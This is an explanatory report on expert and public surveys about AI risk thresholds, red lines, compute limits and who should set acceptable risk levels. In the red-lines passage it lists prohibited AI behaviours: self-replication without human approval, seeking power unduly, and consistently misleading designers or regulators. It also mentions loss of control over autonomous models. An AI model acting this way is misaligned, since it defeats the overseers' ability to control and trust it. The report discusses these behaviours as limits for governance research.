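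Some of the agreement offers limited guidance. Participants said that thresholds should be justified (1.42), which is hard to oppose, but they had no clear favourite among the ways of justifying one. For risk thresholds, they gave mild and almost equal support to expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about using the risks people already accept in activities such as driving (-0.02). They agreed more strongly that limits from other industries might not apply to AI (0.82). This is compatible with their support for using those limits if people treat them as a starting point, but how far to depart from them remains open.

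### Where they were divided or undecided

About 32% of participants neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the largest neutral share for any statement. The statement covered every type of threshold at once, so someone who wanted numerical thresholds for compute but not for capabilities might have chosen the neutral option.

The strict rule's average of 0.00 could mean that everyone was neutral, but it is unlikely to mean that two equal camps strongly disagreed with each other. If half the participants had somewhat agreed and half had somewhat disagreed, the standard deviation would have been 1, and extreme answers would have raised it further. The survey's most divisive statement had a standard deviation of 0.97, and the strict rule wasn't among the five most divisive. The statement about the strict rule also combined a conclusion with a reason for it, so a participant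 who opposed strict rules because they are inflexible, and not because the estimates are poor, had no obvious way to answer.

Participants were more divided over whether capability thresholds should determine when a company pauses development (0.50). Support rose to 0.83 when the statement specified that the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, and to 1.27 when it specified that the model had crossed a red line. Many of the doubts may therefore have been about pausing while safeguards could still solve the problem.

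Participants were most divided on the statement that some thresholds should use training compute. They largely agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), and they gave moderate support to using it as a filter (0.68). In the consultation, twenty-six participants wanted compute thresholds only alongside other types, three thought they were enough on their own, and four strongly opposed them. Fourteen suggested thresholds based on how a company deploys a model and how many people use it, which would better capture the diffuse harms that capability tests miss.

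The experts also supported a second, lower limit more than the Seoul commitments do. They supported a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), a level below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and the ALARP principle in between (0.90). But they were neutral when asked directly whether there should be two tiers of risk thresholds (0.02). Some may have wanted more than two, and most wanted separate limits for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22).

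### Private-sector and other respondents

The survey found its largest differences between sectors on these statements:

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should identify models that need further scrutiny | -0.17 | 0.79 |
| Models with published weights should have separate thresholds | -0.42 | 0.52 |
| A company should notify an independent public body if a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
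| The limitations of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and assess | 0.67 | 1.45 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | -0.08 | 0.70 |

Self-interest is one possible explanation, because the first three proposals would give companies more duties. It would also explain why the private sector was less worried about the tests, which companies mostly run themselves. But private-sector respondents also supported notifying a public body, though less strongly, and the private sector includes more than the companies that build frontier models. The participants who agreed to be named include people from the consultancy PwC and from Holistic AI, which might gain business from stricter checks.

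The private-sector group was also small. It had about 25 people, if the published breakdown by sector describes the 116 who finished the survey. If five people in the group had answered "somewhat agree" instead of "somewhat disagree", its average would have been 0.4 higher. With 98 statements, a few differences between sectors would appear by chance, although the ones on compute and published weights are probably too large to be due to chance.

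The last row is about the indirect method, which derives a capability threshold from a limit on harm. Private-sector respondents were neutral about it, which fits how developers have set their thresholds.

ACT | The App Association, a trade association of small technology companies, took no side. Its submission to the consultation, *Comments of ACT*, proposed no threshold and no way of setting one. Instead, ACT asked the OECD to follow ACT's own AI principles and its framework for sharing responsibility for healthcare AI among developers, distributors and users.

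### How much weight the survey can bear

Around 160 people answered the first questions, but only about 113 answered the last ones. The consultation wasn't a sample of the general public either. Its participants included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, as well as Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker, who have both published research on compute thresholds. Three people took part in both exercises.

A more serious limitation is that the survey didn't ask whether thresholds are a good idea. It asked what they should be like, so a sceptic could agree that any threshold should be verifiable while thinking that none would work. Some participants expressed such doubts in their comments. The survey also didn't ask which harms are suited to thresholds, so a high rating for "enforceable" is not evidence that experts think a threshold for damage to elections could be enforced.

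The answers also predate the models and incidents of 2026. Participants strongly supported checking models before release (1.46), gave less support to checks during training (0.83), and were roughly neutral about checks before training (0.46). Experts might well rate early checks higher after OpenAI's incidents during testing and training, but nobody seems to have repeated the survey.

### The Paris discussion

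In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together a smaller group at the French summit, including people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, SaferAI and the EU AI Office. The OECD account doesn't give the number of people who held each view, so it is better evidence of which arguments experts take seriously than of how many experts agree with them.

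Participants doubted the comparison with aviation and nuclear power, and warned against applying one standard of evidence to every AI risk. Cybercrime, for example, is an established problem, while loss of control over an autonomous model is a much newer one. They also warned against groupthink, and wanted developers' focus on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy to be regularly reassessed against a wider range of harms.

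A later study gives some support to the second warning. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Each expert chose their three greatest concerns from 24 risks, and no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, the concentration of power second, at 23.5%, and disinformation third. Developers' thresholds mostly cover weapons and cyberattacks and leave out the concentration of power.

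The warning about hidden value judgements also applies to surveys. The average of 0.61 for borrowing limits from other industries partly reflects how cautious these participants are.

### Third parties and red lines

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* surveyed 76 experts on red lines set by a third party that would immediately halt a model's development or deployment, a stricter arrangement than most of those in the OECD survey. In each area of risk, including diffuse harms, between 51% and 78% agreed that this would reduce the risk effectively. Almost all (97%) thought it technically feasible.

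However, the experts in the study had to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and competent regulators oversaw it. Under those assumptions, halting dangerous models would almost certainly help. The assumptions largely leave out the difficult part, which is deciding where to set the threshold. Only six of the experts (7.9%) came from industry, and the study's lead author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

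Supporters of international red lines want governments to agree on a few limits that no company may cross. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed five, which the OECD survey reproduces:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
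- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The main attraction of these red lines is that a company can't justify crossing them by promising better safeguards. But "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" need definitions, so the red lines have the same measurement problems as ordinary thresholds. The red line on cyberattacks is based on what a model can do, so GPT-6 Astra arguably crossed it before OpenAI released the model with safeguards. Supporters would say that OpenAI should have stopped, while critics would reply that defenders need such models too.

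Some campaigners accept that a red line needs a test. The Global Council for Responsible AI is developing its own red lines, and one of its commissioners argues in Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* that they must become technical requirements that independent assessors can check. For example, a company that promises human oversight should have to show that someone can interrupt the system.

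### Have views moved?

Experts seem to have become more worried about AI, but there is little evidence on whether they have changed their minds about thresholds. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10%, up from 5% in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, and only about 10% of the people it contacted responded.

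Saeri and colleagues asked experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. With practical and cost-effective measures, five risks still exceeded 10%. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk management frameworks would class a 10% chance over five years as intolerable.

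That chance is about 2% a year. The UK's Health and Safety Executive suggested treating an accident that kills 50 people as intolerable at roughly a hundredth of that frequency. The comparison is loose, because the experts were judging AI as a whole rather than a single model, and because $100 billion in losses counted even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues also caution that these estimates are the experts' beliefs, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

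Polling after the summer of 2026 suggests considerable support among AI researchers for slowing down. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% of the 103 AI researchers Cybernews questioned in October wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it.

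In a September poll for Politico, 45% to 51% of people in six Western countries favoured a pause in AI development, and 31% to 40% wanted it to continue, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In October 2025, 25% of Australians saw a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023 (Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025)).

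Few polls measure how much risk people find acceptable. Noetel (2026) describes one such survey, of 933 Australians, in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. In it, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The incidents of 2026 can't explain these answers, because the survey's technical report dates from November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026).

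The demand that AI be "as safe as aviation" is clear, but it could imply very different limits on risk. Noetel gives aviation's risk of death as 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. If regulators applied the first figure to each chatbot conversation, and people had a billion conversations a day, the limit would allow about 12,000 deaths a year. If regulators applied the second figure to AI as a whole, the limit would allow 150. The answers on trade-offs are probably more informative, because those questions at least made people consider what they would give up.

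### Who should decide?

In the OECD survey, participants preferred that thresholds be set by panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They were neutral about governments and companies setting them together (-0.03), mildly opposed to governments doing so alone (-0.42), and firmly opposed to leaving it to companies for now and governments later (-1.03).

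Companies know their models best and can revise a threshold within weeks when a new ability appears. A regulator that wrote a detailed capability threshold in 2024 would probably have had to rewrite it several times by the end of 2026. But a company that sets its own limit profits from a lenient one, and the people who would bear the risk may have no say. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework, apparently OpenAI's, 0% for how the developer decided what risk to tolerate. It found no evidence that the developer had consulted the public or regulators about that decision.

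Governments can enforce a limit and can be voted out. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues held governments, regulators and standards bodies about as responsible for dealing with AI risks as the developers of general-purpose models. However, governments lack the companies' technical knowledge, and a government that wants its country to lead in AI, or wants to use a powerful model for its own cyber operations, has reasons to set a lenient limit. National limits could also differ widely, as they already do for the transport of dangerous substances.

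A mixed panel is probably popular because it prevents any one group from controlling the result. The survey's wording may also have helped, since it included nearly everyone and didn't specify who would choose the members or what would happen if they disagreed. Large companies can afford to send experts to every meeting, but a small charity may not be able to. A panel can also reach agreement by choosing vague words. Many outside groups took part in drafting the EU's code of practice, and the final text still lets each developer propose its own acceptable level of risk.

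The case for involving the public is that deciding how much danger to accept isn't a technical question. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical way to certify AI systems, argues that society must set the acceptable failure rate through public deliberation before anyone tests the system. Testing can't reveal what that rate should be, and the paper rules out letting the developer choose it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of people in the United States support independent safety standards for AI companies.

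Experts in the OECD survey favored public input less (0.66) than input from academics (1.43) or companies (1.12). Some pointed out that most people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. This is a good objection to asking the public whether a 25-point rise in a test score is dangerous, but a weak one to asking whether a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack is worth the benefits of a new model, since experts have no special authority on that question.

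*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists public input and mixed panels as proposals for setting acceptable levels of risk. These proposals are easier to reconcile if different people decide different parts of a threshold. Elected governments could set the limit on harm after consulting the public. A panel of specialists, including some from the companies, could work out which capabilities would exceed that limit, and accredited outsiders could run the tests. Companies would then choose the safeguards. The OECD survey can't show how many experts would support this arrangement, because its question about who should set "thresholds" treated that as a single decision.
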